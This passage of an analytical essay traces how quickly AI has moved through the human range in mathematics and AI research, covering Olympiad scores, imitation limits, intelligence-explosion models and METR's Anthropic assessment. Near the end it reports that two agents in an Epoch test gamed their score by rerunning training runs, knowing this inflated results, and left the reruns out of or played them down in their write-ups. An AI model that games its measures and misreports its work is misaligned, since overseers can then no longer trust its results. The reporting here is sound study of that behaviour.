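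An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35 in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that both companies' systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits OpenAI's result to three people who spent two months on it, using general-purpose reinforcement learning.

AI models earned their first perfect scores at the maths Olympiad in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote had earned all 42 points. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. RedNote said the rules barred human help during the test.

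The best AI scores of 2024, 2025 and 2026 were 28, 35 and 42, a rise of one problem a year. This understates the progress, because the 2024 systems had extra time and human translators. Because 42 is the maximum score, the contest can no longer distinguish a system that equals the best contestants from one that is far better.

### The Olympiad bet

The gold medals also settled a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In November 2021 they exchanged forecasts on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold between 2022 and 2025. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano later confirmed that he had lost.

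Christiano proposed how much credit the winner should get. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit", the unit for a factor of two, because he had given that outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get only an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was barely higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Neither had expected a gold medal, so the result shows that both underestimated progress in mathematics, Christiano by more.

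Christiano had also said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would change his mind somewhat less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. In 2025 both companies' systems missed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

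The bet was a poor test of whether AI progress comes in jumps. Christiano called it mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in programs that prove theorems, so even a sudden advance would be little reason to expect jumps in areas where many companies were already competing.

One reader of the bet, who had been on the jury of another hard contest, argued for discounting a gold medal because specialised programs can solve some Olympiad problems through long algebraic calculations. On a favourable set of problems, such as the 2015 set, such a program might score 35 without coming close to solving the sixth problem. The winning systems of 2025 also scored exactly 35 and missed the sixth problem, but they were language models writing proofs in ordinary prose, so they are better evidence of general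 mathematical ability than the terms of the bet required.

### From contests to research

Unlike a contest problem, a research problem has no known answer, and nobody knows beforehand whether the available methods can solve it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, a report by The Decoder, describes how nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

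A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits it to Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

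AI has made slower progress on elliptic curves, which are given by a certain kind of cubic equation. A curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. That is quick by the standards of the field, but Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier. AI therefore extended an established method rather than finding the decisive argument itself, as it did on the unit distance problem. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit.

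The length of the crossing in mathematics depends on which of these results marks the top. Starting from the children's word problems of October 2021, language models took three years and nine months to reach Olympiad gold, four years and nine months to reach a perfect score, and just over five years to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician had managed in more than 160 years. Any reasonable top mark for proving theorems now lies within about five years of the bottom one. The Riemann result doesn't show that AI working alone is superhuman at every part of mathematical research, since Alpöge guided the AI for much of the way.

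The bottom mark, and therefore the five-year crossing time, applies to only one kind of system, which started with broad knowledge of language and little ability to reason. Computers were superhuman at arithmetic long before 2021. According to VentureBeat, short formal proofs by an OpenAI program, GPT-f, had also entered a library used by mathematicians while language models were still failing at word problems.

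### Which tasks have a crossing time

A list of crossing times leaves out every task on which AI has not finished crossing the human range. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists studies of chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Four of the five are games, with fixed rules and a clear winner. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* covers a less tidy selection. It dates beginner-level summaries of texts to 2005 and average human ones to 2019, but gives no date for superhuman ones. It also found that machines were still below people at most tasks that need dexterity. If researchers counted such unfinished crossings, the typical time would be longer.

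Another kind of selection works in the opposite direction. People have measured chess programs for so long partly because AI took so long to master chess. On tasks that AI mastered quickly, there may be no record of when it passed beginners, since researchers often compare their systems only with experts. For poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that AI took 18 years, from 1997 to 2015, to go from "better than average" to superhuman play in limit Texas hold 'em, but it gives no good evidence of when AI passed beginners.

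Mathematics is also a selected example. It stands out in 2026 because AI has done so well at it, partly because computers can easily check proofs. Other intellectual work may not follow at the same pace.

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace argued that slow crossings on narrow tasks are still evidence about general AI. The clear cases of fast crossing at the time were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic and simple board games. Even backgammon had taken about two decades. If a general system combines many skills, and each crosses the human range gradually and at a different time, its overall ability should also rise gradually. Grace also saw no clear reason why a more general method should advance faster than a narrow one.

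Mathematics is some evidence against that last point. OpenAI's gold-winning model used general-purpose training, and language models went from word problems to Olympiad gold in a tenth of the time chess programs took to go from beginner to champion. The argument about bundles of skills has held up better, as AI's uneven abilities show.

Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster. A chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles. For human brains, Grace's very rough estimate is 300 points per doubling in size. A doubling is about seven standard deviations of human brain size, which the weak correlation between size and intelligence turns into about two standard deviations of intelligence. If AI came to use methods that scale as well as brains seem to, it could cross the range much faster than chess programs did. As Grace says, each step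 of the estimate is shaky, and nobody has shown that language models scale this way.

### Are crossings getting shorter?

The two shortest crossings, ImageNet and mathematics, began in 2012 and 2021, while the three longest began decades earlier. Part of this apparent trend comes from which crossings had time to finish. AI Impacts published its studies in 2020, so they could include a completed crossing that began in 2012 only if it took eight years or less. Go also breaks the pattern if the cases are ordered by when they ended, since it finished two years after ImageNet and took at least ten times as long.

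A better reason to expect shorter crossings is that developers now increase their spending and computing power much faster. Chess shows how much this could matter. At 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware, the 2,102 points from beginner to superhuman would have taken 35 to 70 doublings if nothing else had improved, or roughly one a year over 49 years.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, now grows about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. At that rate, the same 35 to 70 doublings would take between 11 and 21 years. The calculation is only illustrative, because better algorithms also helped chess programs, and the Elo gain from doubling hardware may not be the same for effective compute. But it shows that AI could now cross the human range in a task as hard as chess in less than half the time, even if that range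 is just as wide.

It doesn't account for the whole difference. Mathematics took about five years, so language models must also have gained more from each doubling than chess programs did, or started with more of the necessary knowledge. Language models had been trained on a vast amount of human mathematics before they attempted their first word problem.

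## Does learning from human examples hold language models near human level?

In the debate that followed Yudkowsky's 2025 concession, one reader suggested that language models crossed the human range more slowly than he had forecast because of how developers train them. Pre-training takes a network from random output to roughly human ability within months, because the internet is full of ordinary human thinking. Examples of the best human thinking are scarce, and there are no examples of anything better. A model that learns by copying should therefore rise quickly to about human level and then slow down, even if the human range is narrow.

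Some AI researchers make much the same argument. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training agents through their work with users, argues that agents trained on a fixed stock of human data can't surpass the people who produced it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) say that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't reach superhuman level on many important subjects. They wrote that developers had used, or soon would use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model.

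A shortage of expert examples would only slow a model's progress. The lack of superhuman examples would stop it near human level, but only if a model can't outperform the examples it learns from, which is disputed.

### Knowledge in place of reasoning

Another reader offered a related explanation, that a huge amount of knowledge can make up for mediocre reasoning. Language models would then be worse at reasoning than their results suggest. They would take years to cross the human range because extra knowledge raises performance less than better reasoning would. Yudkowsky could still be right that only small differences in the brain separate ordinary people from geniuses.

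The main evidence is how much text the models need. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts a young child's exposure at 10 million to 100 million words, compared with 1 trillion to 10 trillion for many current models. By college age a person has encountered about 350 million words, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), so these models get roughly 3,000 to 30,000 times as many words as that person. The same paper warns that the comparison may be misleading, because people encounter words in a rich setting of sights and events while a language model gets only the text.

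Children also become better at learning as they go. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed repeated vocabulary records of 1,841 children. In its model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as age raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts the same. If κ is higher, later hours count for more. The estimates for children range from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, whereas at 1 it would only double them.

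Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ stayed around 1. As children grow, their memory and processing speed improve, and they use the language they already know to work out new words. It is unclear whether pre-training gives a model anything similar. Large models can pick up a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but usually only after training on far more data than a child gets.

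A better test of learning would use tasks on which prior knowledge is little help. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players got five attempts at each game, except the hardest, which allowed ten. The agents could keep notes between attempts, but their underlying models weren't retrained.

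| Player | Peak score | Average score | Points gained per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Top three humans | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 |

The best person improved faster and peaked higher than any agent, and the top players tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less. But Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher average than the best person, and its peak was slightly above that of the top three people as a group. The gap is much smaller than the word counts would suggest, even though Li and colleagues chose the human groups by peak score, which makes those groups look better.

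*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), however, found that agents often write plausible reflections on a game but struggle to turn them into lasting changes in how they play. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

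AI systems may not always need so much data. One participant in the argument over Yudkowsky's concession pointed out that game programs can generate data so easily by playing against themselves that researchers have hardly tried to make them learn from less. Larger networks also tend to need fewer examples, and today's networks are still much smaller than a brain.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

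Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that learning from human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, because pre-training rewards the model for predicting text, which can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page lists 8,633 followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that has seen 8,633 and must predict what comes next has to find the factors.

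Much other text is like this. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists may not have been able to predict. People spend days polishing an essay, but a model has to predict each word in a single pass through its network. Even human mistakes are hard to predict. An actress who can guess which errors someone will make, and act them out, is less error-prone than the person she is playing.

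Yudkowsky also wrote that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that brains predict too, and that there is no limit to how well one could predict what the eyes will see next. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the idea that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote it. His argument does rebut that idea, because training keeps rewarding better prediction past the human level.

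But rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size will acquire it, and Yudkowsky himself didn't expect these models to factor large numbers. Even a model that predicts people perfectly will still write what people would write, including their mistakes, as the actress does. It has to be used differently to do better than its sources.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

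Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out one way of doing this. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the training data, and expert i makes move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model that copies the data perfectly learns the average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If a model exactly imitates a group of experts, its expected result is the average of theirs, so it can't do better on average than the best of them. This part of the argument for a ceiling can be proved mathematically.

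The way round this is to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest outputs. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among six bad moves, so each bad move gets 10%. A model that copies them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 that rises to 73%, and near zero the model almost always finds it. The model is in effect taking a majority vote among the players, and their separate mistakes cancel out.

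Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned only to predict the next character in a written record of a game, without being given the rules or the board. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

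At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on the weaker players gained about 450 points, which would give it an expected score of roughly 93% against the best player it had learned from. Most of the gain came from a few positions. The low temperature raised that model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Ordinary players often play reasonably well until one blunder, and a low temperature acts like a vote among them that removes many of the blunders.

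The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better players choose more similar moves, which leaves less disagreement to average out. They found that the higher-rated group's moves varied less, at least in positions common enough to measure. A vote also fails when many people make the same mistake. If half the players fall into the same trap and 40% see the best move, the low-temperature model will fall into the trap every time.

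*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further ways for a model to outperform all its sources. It can learn each subject mainly from the people who know it best, because lawyers, for example, write more about law than cryptographers do. It can also combine what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. In one experiment, simulated experts each knew 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on data from 100 of these experts got over 80% of the facts right.

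So imitation doesn't limit a model to the level of any one person. It could plausibly match everyone's pooled knowledge with much of the error removed, which nobody alive has. But that is different from having new ideas. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and their chess models stopped far below the best human players.

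### Progress at the human line

Overall measurements don't show AI progress slowing as systems approach human level, as it should if learning from human examples were holding them back. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at an MIT research centre, charts how long AI took to match people on standard tests, up to 2023. On a test from 1998 it took until 2015, and on newer tests it took less and less time. The human score on such tests is often not the best human's, though, so the chart mostly covers the lower part of the human range. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's ranking goes higher, and the leading models moved from skilled generalist to expert level on it in about a year.

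The reader who proposed the ceiling answered this kind of evidence by saying that progress had slowed relative to pre-training, which needs little human help, whereas researchers have had to invent each step since. Both sides could agree on the yearly rate of progress and still disagree about whether it had slowed, because they were using different baselines.

Steady progress is also weak evidence about whether imitation limits models, because developers changed their methods. By 2025 they were relying much more on reinforcement learning. If gains from learning from human text slowed while gains from reinforcement learning grew, overall progress could still look steady.

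Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes that AI won't stop at human level and gives three reasons. AI is already superhuman at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. Systems are also becoming more general, so they should surpass humans at more tasks. Finally, Shah and colleagues looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the level of the best humans and found none, though they admit that this last reason is "somewhat anecdotal".

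The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether imitation has a ceiling. The best Go programs learned by playing against themselves, and the protein program AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures rather than from scientists' guesses. Shah and colleagues count such methods as part of the current approach to AI. AI could therefore have no human ceiling, as they assume, even if copying people has one, as Silver and Sutton argue.

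### Learning from a check instead of an example

Reinforcement learning can get past human examples because it needs a way of scoring answers, not a supply of good ones. Suppose a model plans delivery routes to ten addresses, and the shortest route in its human examples is 50 kilometres. Training then goes as follows:

1. The model proposes four routes, of 54, 52, 50 and 47 kilometres.
2. A program checks that each route visits every address and adds up the distances.
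3. The training algorithm compares each route with the average, 50.75 kilometres. The longest is 3.25 kilometres worse than average and the shortest is 3.75 better.
4. The algorithm adjusts the network so that the choices behind the shorter routes become more likely and those behind the longer ones less likely.
5. The model proposes new routes and the cycle repeats.

After a few rounds, the average might fall to 49 kilometres. A 50-kilometre route, as good as the best human example, would then be worse than average, and training would steer the model away from it. Imitation would have kept that route as the target. This kind of training requires a way to measure a route's length, but nobody has to know beforehand that a 47-kilometre route exists.

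The same method works on proofs. AlphaProof, one of the two DeepMind systems that together earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. Silver and Sutton report that it then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

Human examples still matter at the start of training. If all of a model's attempts fail, they all get the same score and the reinforcement learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it has very little. Imitating human examples makes early successes common enough for reinforcement learning to build on, so the two methods work better together than either does alone.

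### Why checking governs speed

Suppose a dispatcher judges the routes by eye instead of measuring them, and distrusts the 47-kilometre one because it looks odd. Training would then steer the model away from its best route. Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human judges usually imposes an "impenetrable ceiling", because a model can't discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. They would rather reward models for real results, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's resting heart rate.

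Real results can take a long time to arrive. A single computer can run a one-second check 86,400 times a day, but when a result takes a year, developers must wait that long before the next round of ideas can build on it, even if they try many ideas at once. For conceptual breakthroughs in mathematics, the wait can be a century, a problem Patel discussed in a June 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics.

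The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If the rule holds, AI should cross the human range quickly on verifiable tasks and more slowly on judgement tasks. Consistent with this, AI crossed the range in mathematics in five years, while agents still fall short of professionals on much of the work that experts have to judge. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence much sooner than before, partly because of fast progress on verifiable tasks.

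This evidence is less conclusive than it looks. Developers have put a lot of money and effort into mathematics and programming, partly because answers there are easy to check, and this may explain some of the rapid progress in those fields. Judgement tasks are also harder to score, so AI could pass the experts at one without anyone being able to tell when it happened.

The prediction would be weakened if AI reached the level of the best experts just as fast on judgement tasks as on easily checked tasks that had received similar investment. A good test would have models and leading scientists choose between research projects, and compare their choices with how the projects turned out years later. If models trained almost entirely on mathematics and code chose better than the scientists soon after mastering proofs, then skill learned on verifiable tasks would be carrying over to judgement,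 and the difficulty of checking a task would matter much less for how fast AI improves at it. The prediction would also be weakened if AI stalled near the best human level for years on a task with a quick and accurate check, despite heavy training and plenty of room to improve.

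## Would AI that does AI research shorten the crossing?

AI research differs from other tasks because getting better at it helps AI get better at everything else. A system that finds better training methods helps its developers build a stronger system, which can then find still better methods. An intelligence explosion is this loop running ever faster. Most of the dispute is about a version in which AI improves only its own software, on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

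### A simple model of the loop

Software quality here means how much a system can do with a given amount of computation, measured so that doubling it has the same effect as doubling the hardware. The number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles is called r. If r is 1 and today's software took 1,000 researcher-years, the next doubling takes another 1,000 and the one after that 2,000.

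For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Now suppose AI does all the research, and its effort per month grows in proportion to software quality. After each doubling AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

AI developers now achieve a hundredfold gain in effective compute in about two years. The table illustrates the effect on crossing times by showing how long software alone would take to produce the same gain if hardware stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms triple effective compute each year, and at that rate the first doubling would take 7.6 months. The last column instead assumes that progress starts out ten times faster, because a company can run many copies of an AI.

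| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a hundredfold gain | Same gain, starting ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 23 months | 2.3 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50 months | 5 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 136 months | 14 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. When r is 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 26 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as software approached its limits. When r is 0.7, progress slows, but far less than it would with a research staff of fixed size, which would take 2.7 times as long for each doubling as for the last.

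For a single crossing, the starting speed can matter more than r. A loop with an r of 0.7 that starts at ten times today's pace achieves the hundredfold gain in 14 months, sooner than a loop with an r of 2 that starts at today's pace. So AI could cross the human range quickly without an intelligence explosion, if automation sped up research enough at the start.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden studied a fuller version of this model for the research group Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They treated r, the initial speed-up and the distance to the ultimate limits of software as uncertain. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

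### Computing power for experiments

The simple model counts only the researchers' work. Researchers also have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for this by assuming that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On this assumption, the speed of research rises with the square root of each input:

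speed of research ∝ √(labour × computing power)

A hundred times as much labour on the same chips then makes research only ten times as fast.

This raises the threshold for an explosion from an r of 1 to an r of 2. Each doubling of software quality still doubles the labour, but it speeds up research by a factor of only √2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. When r is 2, that factor is 1 and progress no longer accelerates. When r is 1, each doubling takes 41% longer.

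The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If the computing power needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as software improved, the same chips could run twice as many experiments after each doubling, and the original formula would apply again. But this doesn't help much if researchers have to run the decisive tests on models as large as the best current ones, because those tests keep using as many chips as the company can spare.

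The evidence doesn't settle this question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data from four AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. Labour replaced it easily in one version of their analysis, but the two had to grow together in the other version, which accounted for the size of the leading models.

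### Tasks that resist automation

Work that AI can't speed up also limits the loop. If a researcher spends half their time writing code and AI makes coding instantaneous, the other half still takes as long as before, so research at most doubles in speed. If AI made coding eight times as fast, research would be only 1.8 times as fast.

Code output per person at Anthropic has also grown eightfold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives this figure for the second quarter of 2026, but warns that it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, compared this output with that of 2021–2024 and asked what the increase implies for research. If the new code is as good as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done,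 though others at METR disagree.

A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that the strict version of the limit would also cap the amount of code researchers produce. If half of the job is something other than coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that other work, they couldn't produce more than twice as much code, let alone eight times. So either the other work is less of a bottleneck than the strict version assumes, or much of the extra code is worth less. Another comment on the post supports the second explanation. Faster coding let the commenter's team try more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

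### Diminishing returns

The number r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra explains that faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, companies made up for the growing difficulty by hiring more people and buying more chips. To keep up a faster pace without buying chips any faster, a company needs its total research labour to grow faster, and it can't hire people that quickly. AI therefore has to speed up the existing staff more and more just to keep progress at its new rate.

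Treating r as constant is also a simplification. Nobody has measured r for software much better than today's, and it could fall long before software reaches any physical limit.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has looked for signs that the loop has already started. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

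The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the 1.9-fold pace continued, a crossing that used to take two years would take just over one.

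The acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Lewis's objection to comparing distances on a capability scale applies here too. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the tests.

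The result also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Including the newest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

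The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its training computation faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It has no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. According to the assessment, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Even the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. METR took no payment for the work.

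Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears directly on the limits above, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works this out in three steps:

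1. Overall progress comes partly from more training computation, which hasn't sped up. Software must therefore be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times.
2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Several months of faster progress have already used up easy ideas, so the figure today must be higher still, perhaps ten times.

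Genewein and colleagues' trends give a similar result. Each year, more hardware multiplies effective compute by 3.75, and better algorithms multiply it by another 3. If hardware kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve 3.2 times as fast to double the speed of total progress, and the square of 3.2 is about ten.

Cotra notes that this fits the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement isn't strong support, because the staff figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, and METR gave them little weight since people had answered without much thought. The calculation depends heavily on the second step. If labour mattered more than computing power, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

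A tenfold speed-up is also a very demanding claim, because it means that each researcher does ten days' work of every kind, including thinking and meetings, in one day. That is more than the equivalent of having ten assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same definition and judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time.

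### What AI can do without help

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't the case at Anthropic. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

OpenAI's measurements are similar. In September the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than measured research activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

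OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

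The doubling since March is impressive, but researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the mix of tasks may have changed. An agent that fails at half of the two-to-four-hour tasks also needs a person to find its failures, which takes up some of the time it saves.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test of whether agents could produce a new idea and carry it through. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch used a method that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced it.

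On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. After accounting for the slowdown, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

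Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several failed experiments. This suggests that carrying out the idea was hard for the models, as well as coming up with it. The test covered only one invention, though, and Owen and Bye stress that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

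Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

These results are compatible with METR's. An agent that writes code and runs experiments can greatly speed up a good researcher's work even if it can't choose a promising idea or report honestly on a failed one. But the loop in the simple model doesn't close until AI can do those tasks too, or until the tasks take people so little time that they no longer delay the research.

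### Is AI research easy to check?

Whether AI learns to do the rest of the research depends partly on how easily a computer can check that work. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics in this respect, because it has many measures of success that a computer can score. These include how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

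Patel also expects narrow skill at AI research to produce general ability, because new learning methods tend to work far beyond the problem that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also works for generating images. Patel and a Princeton student compared public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 and found that most of the improvement came from better filtering and artificially generated text. AI researchers can do both without being experts in the subjects the data covers.

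One of Patel's critics replied that defining a measure that models can't game is most of the work. Epoch's test supports this, because the agents had a clear score to improve and improved it by exploiting chance. Epoch's staff noticed only by checking the submissions closely, and an automated loop would need something other than staff to do that checking.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Their figures look more comparable than they are, because they refer to different events.

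The AI Futures Project, a group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two of them. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company could reach that point and still do better by using both human and automated researchers. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, which makes it close to superintelligence.

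| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if developers don't slow down | about 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | over 50% |
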